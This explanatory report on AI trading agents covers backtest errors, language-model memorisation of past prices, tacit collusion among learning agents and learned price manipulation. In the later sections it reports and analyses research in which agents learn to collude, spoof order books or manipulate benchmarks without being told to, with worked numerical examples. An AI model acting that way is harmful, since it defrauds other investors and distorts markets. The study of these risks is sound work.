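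Timing errors can make a losing strategy look profitable in a backtest. Using 2026 data, Wang tested a rule of buying a share for a day after a headline reported good results or a better outlook, and betting against it after a bad one. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the backtest filled those trades at prices from before the news. When each trade was made at the next opening price instead, the rule lost 0.067%. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that even without such errors, the same strategy can get materially different Sharpe ratios from different backtesting software.

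If a simulator fills orders at better prices than the real market would, the gap widens as the orders grow. An owner can check for this by starting with small real orders and increasing their size slowly.

### Markets that change after training

An agent learns the odds that held during its training period. If prices kept recovering after every fall then, a Q-learning agent will have a high estimate of the value of buying after a fall. By the time the recoveries stop, the agent may have almost stopped experimenting, so it has to lose money on that action many times before it tries another. Other traders can cause this change by finding the same pattern and trading on it until the profit disappears.

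Wang's results for two fixed rules show how much the period matters. The first rule follows trends, and the second buys after positive headlines.

| Rule | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 (to 11 November) |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trend following | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| Positive headlines | +23.4% | −16.3% | +2.0% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |

Anyone choosing on the 2020 results would have accepted either rule, but only one went on to do well. Testing over several kinds of market helps, but Xu and colleagues found that the longest continuous test on real prices lasted less than a year in eight of the ten papers where they could measure it.

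A changed market shows up as a decline in performance that starts around some date while the code and the quality of the fills stay the same. A run of bad luck looks the same for a long time. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio drops from 1 to 0, it takes about four years of returns before the new average lies two standard errors below the old one.

### Language models that remember the past

Ordinary trading software tested on 2022 prices gets all its information about 2022 from the test. A language model trained in 2025 has already learned from text about 2022, including which shares fell and why. It can seem to forecast prices when it is recalling them, a problem known as contamination. This can happen only when the test prices date from before the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from.

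*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) showed that GPT-4o could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 on some past dates. When told to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, the model was right for 98% of quarters after 2010, as if it had received no such instruction. For quarters after its real cutoff, in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. The 98% is far too high to be forecasting, though the 40% is imprecise because it covers at most about eight quarters.

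Hiding names and dates only partly prevents a model from relying on memory. GPT-4o identified each of seven big technology companies more than 85% of the time from transcripts of calls with investors, even with names, numbers and dates removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that no test on a period the model remembers can separate skill from memory, because a correct answer could come from either.

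It is less clear how much this inflates trading profits. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published agents, all on GPT-4o, through six months of 2021, before the model's cutoff, and six months of 2024, after it. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. When Li and colleagues altered key inputs, such as news and prices, at important moments before the cutoff, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

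That is strong evidence of a problem, but it is a poor measure of the problem's size. An annualised Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4, and results from five agents trading the same shares are not independent. Performance can also drop after the cutoff when a model has not memorised any answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, gave five leading models forecasting questions that were all settled after the models' cutoffs. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because their general knowledge was more up to date for those questions.

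Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, since general knowledge should go stale gradually. They also show that even a partial memory of an outcome can greatly reduce the error. If it moves a forecast halfway to the truth, the squared error falls by 75%. Their questions were not about trading, but the arithmetic applies to any forecast scored by squared error.

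Wang found that a model can remember a period without profiting from it. GPT-5.6 Luna, given no data, guessed how individual shares had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The figure was 0.25 for moves after its training cutoff. Yet its forecasts were no better when it saw the companies' real names. Across several models, agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mostly because they held more stock. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a more direct test of whether a model's forecasts work better for the outcomes it is more likely to recall.

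### What live trading adds

An agent can't have memorized live prices, because nobody has written about them yet. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had agents running on 21 models invest pretend money at live prices for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. All 21 made money in American shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3% and Sharpe ratios of up to 2.64. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, 17 of the 21 lost money, and returns ranged from −58% to +21%. Doing well in one market was almost unrelated to doing well in the other.

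The best Sharpe ratio is less impressive than it looks because the test lasted only 50 days. Over that period the standard error is 2.2, and the best of 21 independent worthless strategies would score about 4.3 on average. The agents chose from the same 15 shares, so their results were not independent and luck would have produced a narrower spread. For the same reason, 21 gains in one market are closer to one independent result than to 21.

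Yu and colleagues argue that the agents were not guessing, because acting on old decisions reduced returns. The evidence comes mainly from Polymarket. In shares, acting on two-day-old decisions raised returns by 0.03%. The test also left out fees and spreads, and it assumed that the agents' trades did not move prices. That assumption is reasonable for small trades in Nvidia shares, but less so for a thinly traded bet.

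Trials with real money have gone badly. In Barton and colleagues' contest, 3,505 accounts traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in early 2026. Only 16.2% made a profit, and the median account ended with 49% of its starting money. The contest was unusually harsh because it regularly eliminated the weakest coin and charged 2.3% per trade, so trading a whole account 30 times would lose half of it to fees. On the later platform, which mostly used pretend money, 15% of the agents active in one August week were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders from the same exchange's leaderboard, though a leaderboard may overstate how well ordinary customers do.

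None of these studies followed one agent from its backtest into real trading, which would be the most direct comparison. Even Li and colleagues' test on a later period used a replay of old prices.

Wang's study shows how much data it takes to judge an agent's skill. It ran six models through replays of 2020, 2022 and 2026, for a total of 91 runs, and measured alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent earned from its exposure to the market and to certain types of share. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, all below the index fund's 12.1%. The models were small and mid-size and made decisions once a week, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026 or for faster trading.

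Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. With one year of returns, the standard error of alpha was about 7.2 points. With that much error, it would take about 23 years to prove from returns alone that an agent beat the market by 3% a year.

A few weeks of live trading are almost useless for ranking agents by skill. Barton and colleagues found that identical setups running 15 minutes apart could end with one losing $88 and the other gaining $21. A short trial is also very unlikely to include a rare crash. But it can show whether orders go through, what they actually cost and whether the agent keeps to its limits.

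An agent's choices accumulate faster than evidence about its profit, and they can show how it makes decisions. The agents on Barton and colleagues' platform saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. They bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which had moved similarly but was not on the list. No owner had asked for this preference, which came from the layout of the screen, and the agents' profit figures would not have revealed it.

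## Can trading agents learn to collude without agreeing to?

Two traders who know the same thing about an asset reduce each other's profit, because when both buy, the price rises and both pay more. They would earn more if each bought less, but each needs a reason to hold back. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals increase their joint profit by competing less, without an agreement. In simulated markets, learning agents have ended up trading this way. It is much less clear why they keep doing so, and whether any of them would react if a rival stopped holding back.

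### Two informed traders in Kyle's market

Kyle's model, in which informed traders hide among noise traders, shows how much there is to gain. Suppose two informed traders know that an asset is worth v dollars more than the market expects, and they order x₁ and x₂ shares. The market maker raises the price by λ for every share in the total order. Noise traders' orders average out to zero, so the first trader can expect:

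profit₁ = x₁ × [ v − λ × (x₁ + x₂) ]

For any given x₂, the first trader does best by ordering (v/λ − x₂)/2. In a Nash equilibrium neither trader gains by changing its own order alone, so both follow this rule and each orders v/(3λ), which is the competitive benchmark. A cartel would maximise joint profit by having each trader order v/(4λ). Putting these orders into the formula gives each trader v²/(9λ) in competition and v²/(8λ) in the cartel, so the cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit as long as λ stays the same.

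A market has unit depth when the noise orders and the asset's value have the same standard deviation, here 1,000 shares and $1. A market maker who breaks even against two competing traders then sets λ so that 1,000 shares move the price by 47 cents. A trader's intensity is its order, in thousands of shares, per dollar of v. It is 0.71 in competition and 0.53 in the cartel. If v is $1, the average results are:

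| | Trader 1 buys | Trader 2 buys | Price rises by | Profit of trader 1 | Profit of trader 2 |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both compete | 707 | 707 | 66.7¢ | $236 | $236 |
| Both hold back | 530 | 530 | 50.0¢ | $265 | $265 |
| Trader 1 breaks away | 795 | 530 | 62.5¢ | $298 | $199 |

A trader that breaks away from collusion earns an extra $33 at the other trader's expense. A cartel therefore needs enforcement, a response by rivals that makes breaking away unprofitable. If trader 2 responds by competing in every later period, trader 1 gains $33 once and loses $29 in each of those periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, those losses have a present value of about $560. Breaking away is unprofitable at any discount factor above 0.53.

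But trader 2 has to notice the change, and traders in Kyle's market can see only the price and the total of all orders, not each other's orders. Breaking away adds 265 shares to a total in which the noise alone has a standard deviation of 1,000, so it is nearly invisible in any one period.

Collusion is also less profitable if the market maker adapts. Once the market maker re-estimates λ from the smaller orders, the cartel's best intensity is 0.50 and its profit is only 6% above the competitive level.

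### What the simulations found

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning agents. In their baseline, two agents trade a new short-lived asset each period, something like an option about to expire. Each agent knows the asset's value, remembers the previous period's price and value, and picks one of 15 order sizes. Noise traders order at random. The market maker estimates its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods. Another group of investors ignores news, buying more when the price is below the asset's average value and selling when it is above. The agents can't communicate, and neither agent's reward includes a term for the other.

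Each setting ran 1,000 times, and each run continued until no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. To score the result, Dou and colleagues used:

Δ = (agents' profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The average score was about 0.75 when the standard deviation of noise orders was 0.1, about 0.7 when it was 100, and lower in between. Goldstein, summarising the work in 2026, places collusion at the low and high ends of the noise range, not in the middle.

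The effect on profits is modest. At low noise, a score of 0.75 meant profits about 10% above the competitive level, because a perfect cartel of two could have exceeded that level by only about an eighth.

The score was the same at low and high noise, but the causes were different. Dou and colleagues call the low-noise cause "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise cause "artificial stupidity".

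### Low noise: punishment that nobody planned

When noise was low, the agents learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They placed small orders as long as the last price was close to what small orders would produce, and large orders when it was further away. Since an unexpectedly large price move usually means that someone has traded too much, the large orders act as a punishment.

An agent's Q-table doesn't record what the other agent did, so it is odd that the agents learn to collude. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the table's entries change.

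While the agents are experimenting, both order at random. Against a random rival, large orders earn more on average, so both agents learn to prefer them whatever the last price was. As the experimenting fades, they choose large orders deliberately, and the price moves a long way every period. They now compete fully and earn little, and the entries for "large price move last time" fall to reflect those low earnings.

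The entries for "modest price move last time" take longer to settle. The agents start with large orders here too. Each large order leads to a large price move, and the update adds the best entry for that new situation, which is now low, so the entry for large orders falls a little every time. The entries for small orders hardly move, because the agents rarely place any. Eventually the entry for large orders drops below those for small orders, and the agents switch. Small orders keep the price move modest, so the agents stay in the better situation and earn more than they did in competition, and the entries for small orders rise.

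After that, the rule in the table is to trade little after a modest price move and a lot after a large one. The second half of the rule is left over from when both agents were competing.

To test for this rule, Dou and colleagues first added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the trained agents. When the extra order was 0.25% of an agent's typical order, the agents did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount each time, as expected from a trigger. In another test, the researchers forced one agent to trade more for one period. That agent earned more immediately, but then both agents traded heavily and lost money. Finally, the researchers removed the last price from the agents' memory, and the score fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the agents relied on that price to collude.

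However, with these settings, price triggers prevailed only while the standard deviation of noise orders was below about 3 units, compared with an agent's typical order of about 100. A busy market would rarely have so little unpredictable uninformed trading relative to one informed trader's order. Price triggers also never appeared when the investors who ignore news were scarce, however low the noise. That case is the closest to Kyle's original model, where informed traders have to trade so cautiously to protect their information that the price reveals little about what any of them did. With four or more agents, each additional one lowered the score.

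### High noise: giving up on good trades after bad luck

At high noise, the agents keep their orders small because they have wrongly learned that large ones are bad. They do not punish an agent that trades more. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to do so, the other carried on as before, even though it lost money as a result.

The example with v = $1 shows how. Suppose trader 2 orders 530 shares. Trader 1 earns $295 on average by ordering 707 shares and $265 by ordering 530. If noise traders happen to buy 1,000 shares in the same period, which is ordinary bad luck, the price rises by another 47 cents. The 707-share order then loses $39, while the 530-share order would still make $15. With a learning rate of 0.15, and ignoring future profits, the agent's entry for the larger order falls from $295 to $245. This is below the $265 entry for the smaller order, so the agent stops placing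 the larger one.

Good luck has no such lasting effect. If noise traders sell and the large order makes a large profit, its entry rises, the agent keeps placing it, and later results bring the entry back to its true value. The agent therefore corrects only its overestimates. This affects small orders too, but their results vary less, so the agent is less likely to abandon them. Dou and colleagues call the result over-pruning. It makes the agent behave as if it disliked risk, although its reward contains no penalty for risk.

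Other simulated markets show the same preference for safe choices. Hao Yang, who discussed Dou and colleagues' paper at a workshop, gave two examples. In Colliard's work, market makers fail to undercut each other's prices. In Yang's own study of currency crises, speculators that learn attack the currency less often.

The two mechanisms differ in how much they depend on patience. A punishment can deter only an agent that cares about later profit. Raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 raised the score at low noise but made almost no difference at high noise.

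The learning rate matters because agents with a low rate are less easily misled by bad luck. At high noise, the score was about 0.2 when both agents used a rate of 0.001 and about 0.8 when both used 0.1. When only one agent had the low rate, it scored about 1.2 and the other about 0.1, because the better learner took most of the profit the other missed.

Dou and colleagues doubt that the problem would disappear just because any owner could gain by installing a better algorithm. In an extension, they let the agents learn their own learning rates too. Both agents settled on high rates, which kept them crude and profitable. This result supports their view less than it seems to, because a real owner doesn't choose software by Q-learning, and one who compared two versions in a test would see the better one win.

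### Who pays, and what happens to prices

When informed traders hold back, the price reflects less of what they know. In the two-trader example, the asset is worth $1 more than expected. The price rises by 67 cents if the traders compete but only 50 if they act as a cartel, so anyone relying on it gets a less accurate estimate of the asset's value.

Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of noise orders. In the example, that ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1. In their simulations, both kinds of collusion made prices less informative, increased mispricing, and reduced liquidity. Liquidity here is the amount noise traders can buy or sell before the market maker has to take on a large position.

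Who loses money depends on how noisy the market is. With low noise, each agent earned about 54 per period, and investors who ignore news lost the combined 108. With high noise, those investors lost 88 and noise traders lost 20. Collusion accounts for only about a tenth of these losses, since competing agents would have taken the other nine-tenths anyway.

In Kyle's original model, the market maker breaks even, so the informed traders' profits come entirely from noise traders. At unit depth, noise traders lose $471 a period to two competing informed traders and $500 to a cartel once the market maker has adjusted to it. If λ instead stays at its competitive level, noise traders lose $471 either way, and the cartel's extra profit comes from the market maker.

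### Would anyone react to a cheat?

Profits close to a cartel's don't prove that a cartel exists. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test whether agents enforce one by punishing a rival that cheats. They pause a simulated market and copy it, including every agent's memory and all future random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to trade more aggressively for one period, then let both versions run. Any difference in the rival's behaviour must come from the forced deviation, and the deviator's profits in the two versions show whether cheating pays.

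The test was first checked to make sure it detects real punishment. It clearly detected punishment between two Q-learners in a well-known pricing game, in which firms set prices and see each other's. When one firm cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much one period later, and the first firm lost money by cutting. A firm that maximises its current profit would also follow a price cut, but only by 0.29 to 0.44 times as much. The test also detected punishment by language models that had been told to punish.

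Q-learners in the Kyle market moved partway from competition to the cartel outcome without punishing deviations. Across 600 simulated markets, their orders moved 86% of the way and their profits 46%. A trader that deviated gained 23% of a period's competitive profit, and its rival's average response was zero, to within 0.003 in intensity. A cartel would not last among traders who knew they could deviate without being punished.

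Tran and Yu traced the small orders to over-pruning. Agents that gave no weight to the future, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less than a cartel would, with a score of 1.24. A single Q-learner with no rival to collude with also traded too little, by about a third at a learning rate of 0.15.

The problem disappeared when they changed the update so that, after each period, the agents corrected the entries for every order they could have placed, not just the one they had placed. The entry for an unlucky order no longer stayed bad just because the agents had stopped trying that order, and the agents traded slightly more than the competitive amount. This update requires an agent to know what the price would have been if it had placed a different order. Dou and colleagues did not use such updates in their own design because they consider that knowledge unrealistic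 in a complex market.

Both papers found over-pruning and no punishment in the Kyle market that Tran and Yu used, but they disagree about the low-noise market. Dou and colleagues found that small deviations from the learned strategy were not profitable there. Tran and Yu ran a market with the same low noise and found that the rival responded to a deviation by increasing its intensity by 0.41, or a quarter of one percent of the competitive intensity of about 167. The response was statistically significant in three of five sets of runs, but it was too weak to make deviating unprofitable. Deviating still gained 0.57, about 1% of the competitive profit of 55.6.

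Tran and Yu's agents also colluded less, closing only 0.28 of the profit gap, compared with about 0.75 for Dou and colleagues. The learning rate may explain much of this difference, since Tran and Yu used 0.15 and Dou and colleagues used 0.01. When Dou and colleagues raised both agents' rates to 0.1, their score dropped to about 0.3. Tran and Yu also list only the last price in these agents' memory, without the last value, which makes it harder to tell a rival's large order from news about the asset. Their result shows that enforcement in trading is fragile because it depends on low noise, the right kind of investors and a well-chosen learning rate, but it doesn't refute the price-trigger finding.

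Training time is another reason for doubt. Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision per second during New York trading hours, that would take between three years and more than 8,000 years. Yang asked whether firms would train for so long, and whether market conditions would stay the same while they did. A firm could train its agent in a simulator instead, but real rivals may not respond as the simulated ones do. On the other hand, Dou and colleagues deliberately gave their agents very little memory, and found that more memory strengthened the price-trigger collusion.

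### Language models reach cartel prices by habit

Tran and Yu ran the same test on language models, and their most useful result is that a cartel-like score can easily arise by accident.

Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, was trained by reinforcement learning in a Kyle market against copies of itself. It learned to order exactly the number its prompt gave as the asset's value, an intensity of 1. At unit depth, where the competitive intensity is 0.71, this is far too aggressive, and the model scored −1.62. With twice as much noise, the benchmark intensities double to 1.41 for competition and 1.06 for the cartel. The same strategy then scored 1.18 and earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. The model traded the same amount when it was alone in the market, and it did not respond at all when a rival deviated.

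When trained against a rival that punishes, the agent instead learned to keep its orders small enough to avoid punishment. Two copies of it then traded almost exactly like a cartel, but neither responded when the other deviated, so there was no punishment to avoid.

The clearest contrast came from the pricing game, in which Tran and Yu trained one set of agents against a rival that copied the agent's last price and another set against a rival that often undercut it. When they paired the resulting agents with copies of themselves, typical pairs from both sets charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an observer could not have told from prices and profits alone which pairs enforced their high prices. Agents from the first set ignored a 10% price cut, so cutting was profitable. Agents from the second set matched the cut in full, which made it unprofitable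 in four of nine training runs.

Models that were prompted but not trained on the market did not punish in their trading. They were prompted to maximise total profit over all periods, with no mention of competition or collusion. Of 140 tests on language-model traders without instructions to punish, including trained ones, two showed a significant response, and about three would be expected by chance. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive intensity. GPT-5.4-nano, when allowed to reason, ordered about half of what it would have ordered alone, whether it had one rival or two. A cartel member would order half with one rival but a third with two.

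In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 did match price cuts in full. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

The agents' words were a poor guide to their actions. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and several open models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send each other messages, about four in five messages proposed acting together, which would probably have led a supervisor reading them to suspect a cartel. But no message contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated.

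These results don't rule out collusion by language models. The newest model in the test dates from April 2026, and it ran at low reasoning effort. The forced deviations also lasted only one period, so the test could have missed an agent that punishes only repeated cheating.

### Is "collusion" the right word?

In the work of Dou and colleagues, the agents choose how much to trade and the market maker sets the price, so Fortune (2025) was wrong to report it as price-fixing by AI trading bots.

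In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected more fundamentally that collusion means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, yet Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. Brown also claims in the title that this is ordinary market behaviour. That claim has some force, because every large trader holds back to avoid moving the price, and Kyle's informed trader does so even without a rival.

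The competitive benchmark already allows for that kind of caution, though. At unit depth, a trader with an intensity of 0.71 takes full account of its own effect on the price. Ordinary caution doesn't explain why the agents in the simulations traded less intensely than that, even though each could have earned more by trading more, at least in the short run.

Collusion without an agreement is called "tacit collusion". According to Goldstein, regulators look for communication or intent because people find it hard to sustain collusion without talking. If algorithms can do it without talking, the absence of messages no longer shows that a market is competitive. Whether the law should change is a separate question, but the economic harm to other investors is the same whether or not anyone agreed to collude.

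This answers Brown where the agents punish each other, but it works less well at high noise. Dou and colleagues count an outcome as collusive if the agents earn more than they would in competition and could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. That definition doesn't require anyone to respond to a deviation, so it includes two agents that are each making the same mistake. Tran and Yu reserve the word "collusion" for outcomes that someone enforces, which excludes most of the trading results. Their usage is more helpful because enforced collusion and shared mistakes need different remedies. Hiding recent prices from the agents ended the collusion that relied on price triggers. It would do nothing for an agent that has stopped placing large orders after a few unlucky trades, which needs a better way of learning.

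## Can an agent learn to manipulate prices without being told to?

A manipulator moves a price artificially and profits from the move. This usually means trading more, or posting orders it doesn't want anyone to accept, whereas colluding agents make money by trading less than they would in competition. An owner doesn't have to ask for manipulation, because an agent rewarded for profit gets the same reward for a dollar earned by distorting a price as for a dollar earned from a good forecast.

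Moving a price normally loses money, though. In the order book for the imaginary share, an agent that bought 600 shares and immediately sold them to the waiting buyers would lose $20.50. Manipulation is profitable only when the agent can gain in some other way, such as by holding a contract whose value depends on the price or by exploiting how other traders react to its orders. In simulated markets with these features, manipulation is often the most profitable strategy. There is less evidence that a learning agent will find that strategy by itself.

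### Losing on the trades to gain on a contract

A benchmark is a published number, such as an average price over some period, that contracts use to settle who owes what. Suppose an agent holds a contract that pays it $400 for every dollar by which a benchmark rises. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of one day's trades in a share worth $100. Other people trade 80 shares at $100, and the agent buys 20 shares at $102. The benchmark comes out at:

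(80 × $100 + 20 × $102) / 100 = $100.40

| | Agent | Traders who sold to the agent | Other side of the contract |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share trades | −$40 | +$40 | |
| Contract | +$160 | | −$160 |
| Total | +$120 | +$40 | −$160 |

The gain is four times the loss, whatever the size of the overpayment, because the contract covers the equivalent of 400 shares and only 100 shares traded. If nobody else changes their behaviour, this kind of manipulation is profitable whenever the contract covers more shares than change hands while the benchmark is set. The most vulnerable benchmarks are therefore those that tie large contracts to a thinly traded market.

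*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) tested the idea in a simulated market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. Each trader entered the market about 50 times, each time to buy or sell one unit of an asset with an average value of 100,000. The ordinary traders bid at random, up to 1,000 away from what they thought the asset was worth. The manipulator also held a contract equivalent to 40 units, and could shift its prices by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that made the contract worth more. The benchmark was again the volume-weighted average price, which earlier research had found fairly hard to distort.

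Shearer and colleagues ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they tested, and looked for Nash equilibria. In every market setting they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500, or 2.5% of the asset's average value. It made less money on its trades than it would have without the shift, but more than made up the difference on the contract.

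The ordinary traders also earned more than they did without manipulation, because the manipulator offered them unusually good prices, so they had no reason to avoid the manipulator or complain. The people on the other side of the contract lost money, and they might not trade in that market.

The manipulator in this experiment chose from strategies that researchers had written, so the result shows that manipulation is profitable but not that an agent would discover it. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of a Q-table. They report that the manipulator again lost money in the market but made larger gains on the benchmark. The other traders still bid by simple fixed rules, so they could not learn to recognise the manipulation.

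An agent that manages a whole portfolio automatically has an incentive to manipulate an asset's price if the portfolio contains both the asset and a contract tied to that price. For an agent rewarded only for its own trades, overpaying for the asset would simply be a loss.

### Spoofing: orders for others to read

A spoofer places orders it means to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The order book for the imaginary share shows how this can work. Buyers want 250 shares at the best buying price, $9.99, and sellers offer 200 at the best selling price, $10.01. Traders often summarise such a book by its volume imbalance:

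imbalance = (shares wanted − shares for sale) / (shares wanted + shares for sale)

This gives 50/450, or 0.11, which is close to balanced. If a trader posts an order to buy another 1,000 shares at $9.99, the imbalance jumps to 0.72. Other traders now expect the price to rise and hurry to buy at $10.01. The trader sells to them at that price, then cancels the 1,000-share order.

Spoofing works only if other traders pay attention to the order book. Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* therefore simulates a market with two kinds of trader, one that ignores the book and one that uses it to predict prices. Spoofing can directly mislead only the second kind. Many real traders also use the book to predict prices. In a survey by the Dutch regulator, the AFM, one of the key inputs to Dutch trading firms' algorithms was volume imbalance, the difference between buy and sell volume in the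 book.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presents an early model of the incentive to manipulate prices. Its trader moves step by step through a grid of portfolios towards a target. A shortage of willing sellers blocks the direct route, but spoofing clears it. From one starting point, the trader needs two steps with spoofing and four without. Spoofing is among the best actions in most positions when honest and manipulative steps cost the same, but only honest actions are optimal when each manipulative step costs 4.53 instead of 1.

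That penalty applied every time. If regulators caught only one spoof in ten, the fine would have to be about ten times as large to deter an agent that maximises expected profit.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also simulated trading on American share indices. Over 92-day periods, spoofing returned 7.68% on average, compared with 6.85% for honest trading and 5.83% for buying and holding. These figures are weak evidence about real spoofing. The honest and spoofing returns have the same standard deviation to six decimal places, which suggests that the simulation added a fixed bonus for spoofing. In the grid, too, the researchers supplied both the manipulative actions and their effects.

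### Spoofing from a list of honest actions

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas asked whether an agent would spoof if spoofing were not on its list of actions. Their agent is a market maker that, in each period, can post a small order to buy or sell, post a large order that expires before its next decision, trade immediately with a market order, or do nothing. Any of these actions can be legitimate. Cartea and colleagues count it as spoofing when the agent posts a large order on one side of the book and then, in the next period, an order on the other side.

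The agent's reward is essentially the usual one for a market maker, with the size of the inventory penalty written α instead of φ. It contains nothing about misleading anyone.

Cartea and colleagues took their probabilities from Nasdaq data for April 2023. For shares in Cisco, these were the chances that an order at the best price would trade within five seconds:

| Order | Sell-heavy book | Balanced book | Buy-heavy book |
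|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| To sell | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| To buy | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

Suppose the agent holds more Cisco shares than it wants and the book is balanced. If it posts a one-share sell order in each of the next two periods, and the book stays balanced, it sells 0.20 shares on average. It can instead post a large buy order, which tilts the book, and then a sell order. In the model, at most one share of a large order can trade, so on average the agent buys 0.10 shares and then sells 0.18.

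Each share traded earns half the spread, so the spoofing plan earns about 40% more than the honest one. But it reduces the agent's inventory by only 0.07 shares, compared with 0.20 for the honest plan. The agent will therefore spoof if its inventory penalty is light and sell honestly if the penalty is heavy.

Cartea and colleagues proved a general version of this. If sell orders fill more easily when the book is buy-heavy, and buy orders fill more easily when it is sell-heavy, the best strategy always includes spoofing for some range of α. They found such a range for every Nasdaq stock they examined. The range shrinks as the spread narrows, because there is less to earn from each trade. An owner who lowers α only because the firm can tolerate more inventory risk could move the agent into that range without realising it.

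The proof is about the best possible strategy and assumes that the agent finds it. Q-learners in the Kyle market often failed to find theirs, because a few unlucky trades led them to avoid large orders. An agent that learns badly might fail to discover spoofing for the same reason.

The fill rates in the table also come from order books that were tilted mostly by ordinary trading. Cartea and colleagues at first assume that a large order from the agent always has the same effect. In an extension, they show that the result still holds if the order tilts the book only sometimes, as long as its effect is substantial. Other traders might still learn to discount large orders that keep disappearing.

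Part of spoofing's advantage may arise because the model lets the agent post only one order at a time. Real market makers quote on both sides at once. With the Cisco figures, an agent that posted small buy and sell orders together in a balanced book would earn 0.41 half-spreads over two periods, compared with 0.28 for the spoofing plan. This agent would not reduce its inventory, but the comparison suggests that a market maker that can quote on both sides would have less reason to spoof.

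Cartea and colleagues also define spoofing more broadly than usual. In their Amazon example, the strategy was optimal only when the agent preferred its large order to trade, because it could then resell the shares quickly and earn the spread twice. A trader who wants an order to trade isn't spoofing in the ordinary sense. In their Cisco example, there was also a range of α in which the agent preferred the order not to trade. The sequence of orders would look the same in both cases, which makes it harder to apply laws that depend on intent.

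When Cartea and colleagues put two learning market makers in the same market, the agents could learn to take advantage of each other's spoofs. If they trained together in the live market, they learned to coordinate. If they trained offline beforehand, whether they coordinated or interfered with each other depended on their starting inventories.

### Buying slowly and selling all at once

In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys to push a price up and then sells at the higher price. A trader who uses no contract or misleading order profits from this only if the purchases raise the price more than the sales lower it.

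Suppose an agent buys 100 shares ten times, starting at $10.00. Each purchase raises the price by one cent, and each order's average price is halfway between the prices before and after it. The agent pays an average of $10.05 per share and leaves the price at $10.10. If price impact is proportional to order size, selling all 1,000 shares at once pushes the price back down by ten cents. The agent receives an average of $10.05 per share, so it gains nothing.

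Studies of individual trades typically find that price impact grows more slowly than order size. If the 1,000-share sale lowers the price by only three cents, the agent sells at an average of $10.085 and makes $35. Real profits would be smaller, because large orders have other costs and the price moves for unrelated reasons while the agent is buying.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a simulated market of this kind. The agent made 21 trading decisions and had to start and finish with no shares. An order for 15 shares had only about 1.3 times the permanent effect on the price of an order for one share. After 500 practice sessions, the agent bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last.

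Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested the trained agent in 1,000 new simulations at each of three levels of volatility. It made a small but statistically significant profit at the two lower levels. It made no significant profit at the highest level, which they based on Microsoft's share price and which was more than five times the middle level.

For comparison, a conventional method that knew the correct form of the price impact but had to estimate its strength from 500 simulated trades lost money on average at all three volatility levels. With 5,000 trades, it still lost money at the highest volatility but did better than the agent at the lowest. An agent may therefore find a manipulative strategy with less data than someone would need to calculate one deliberately.

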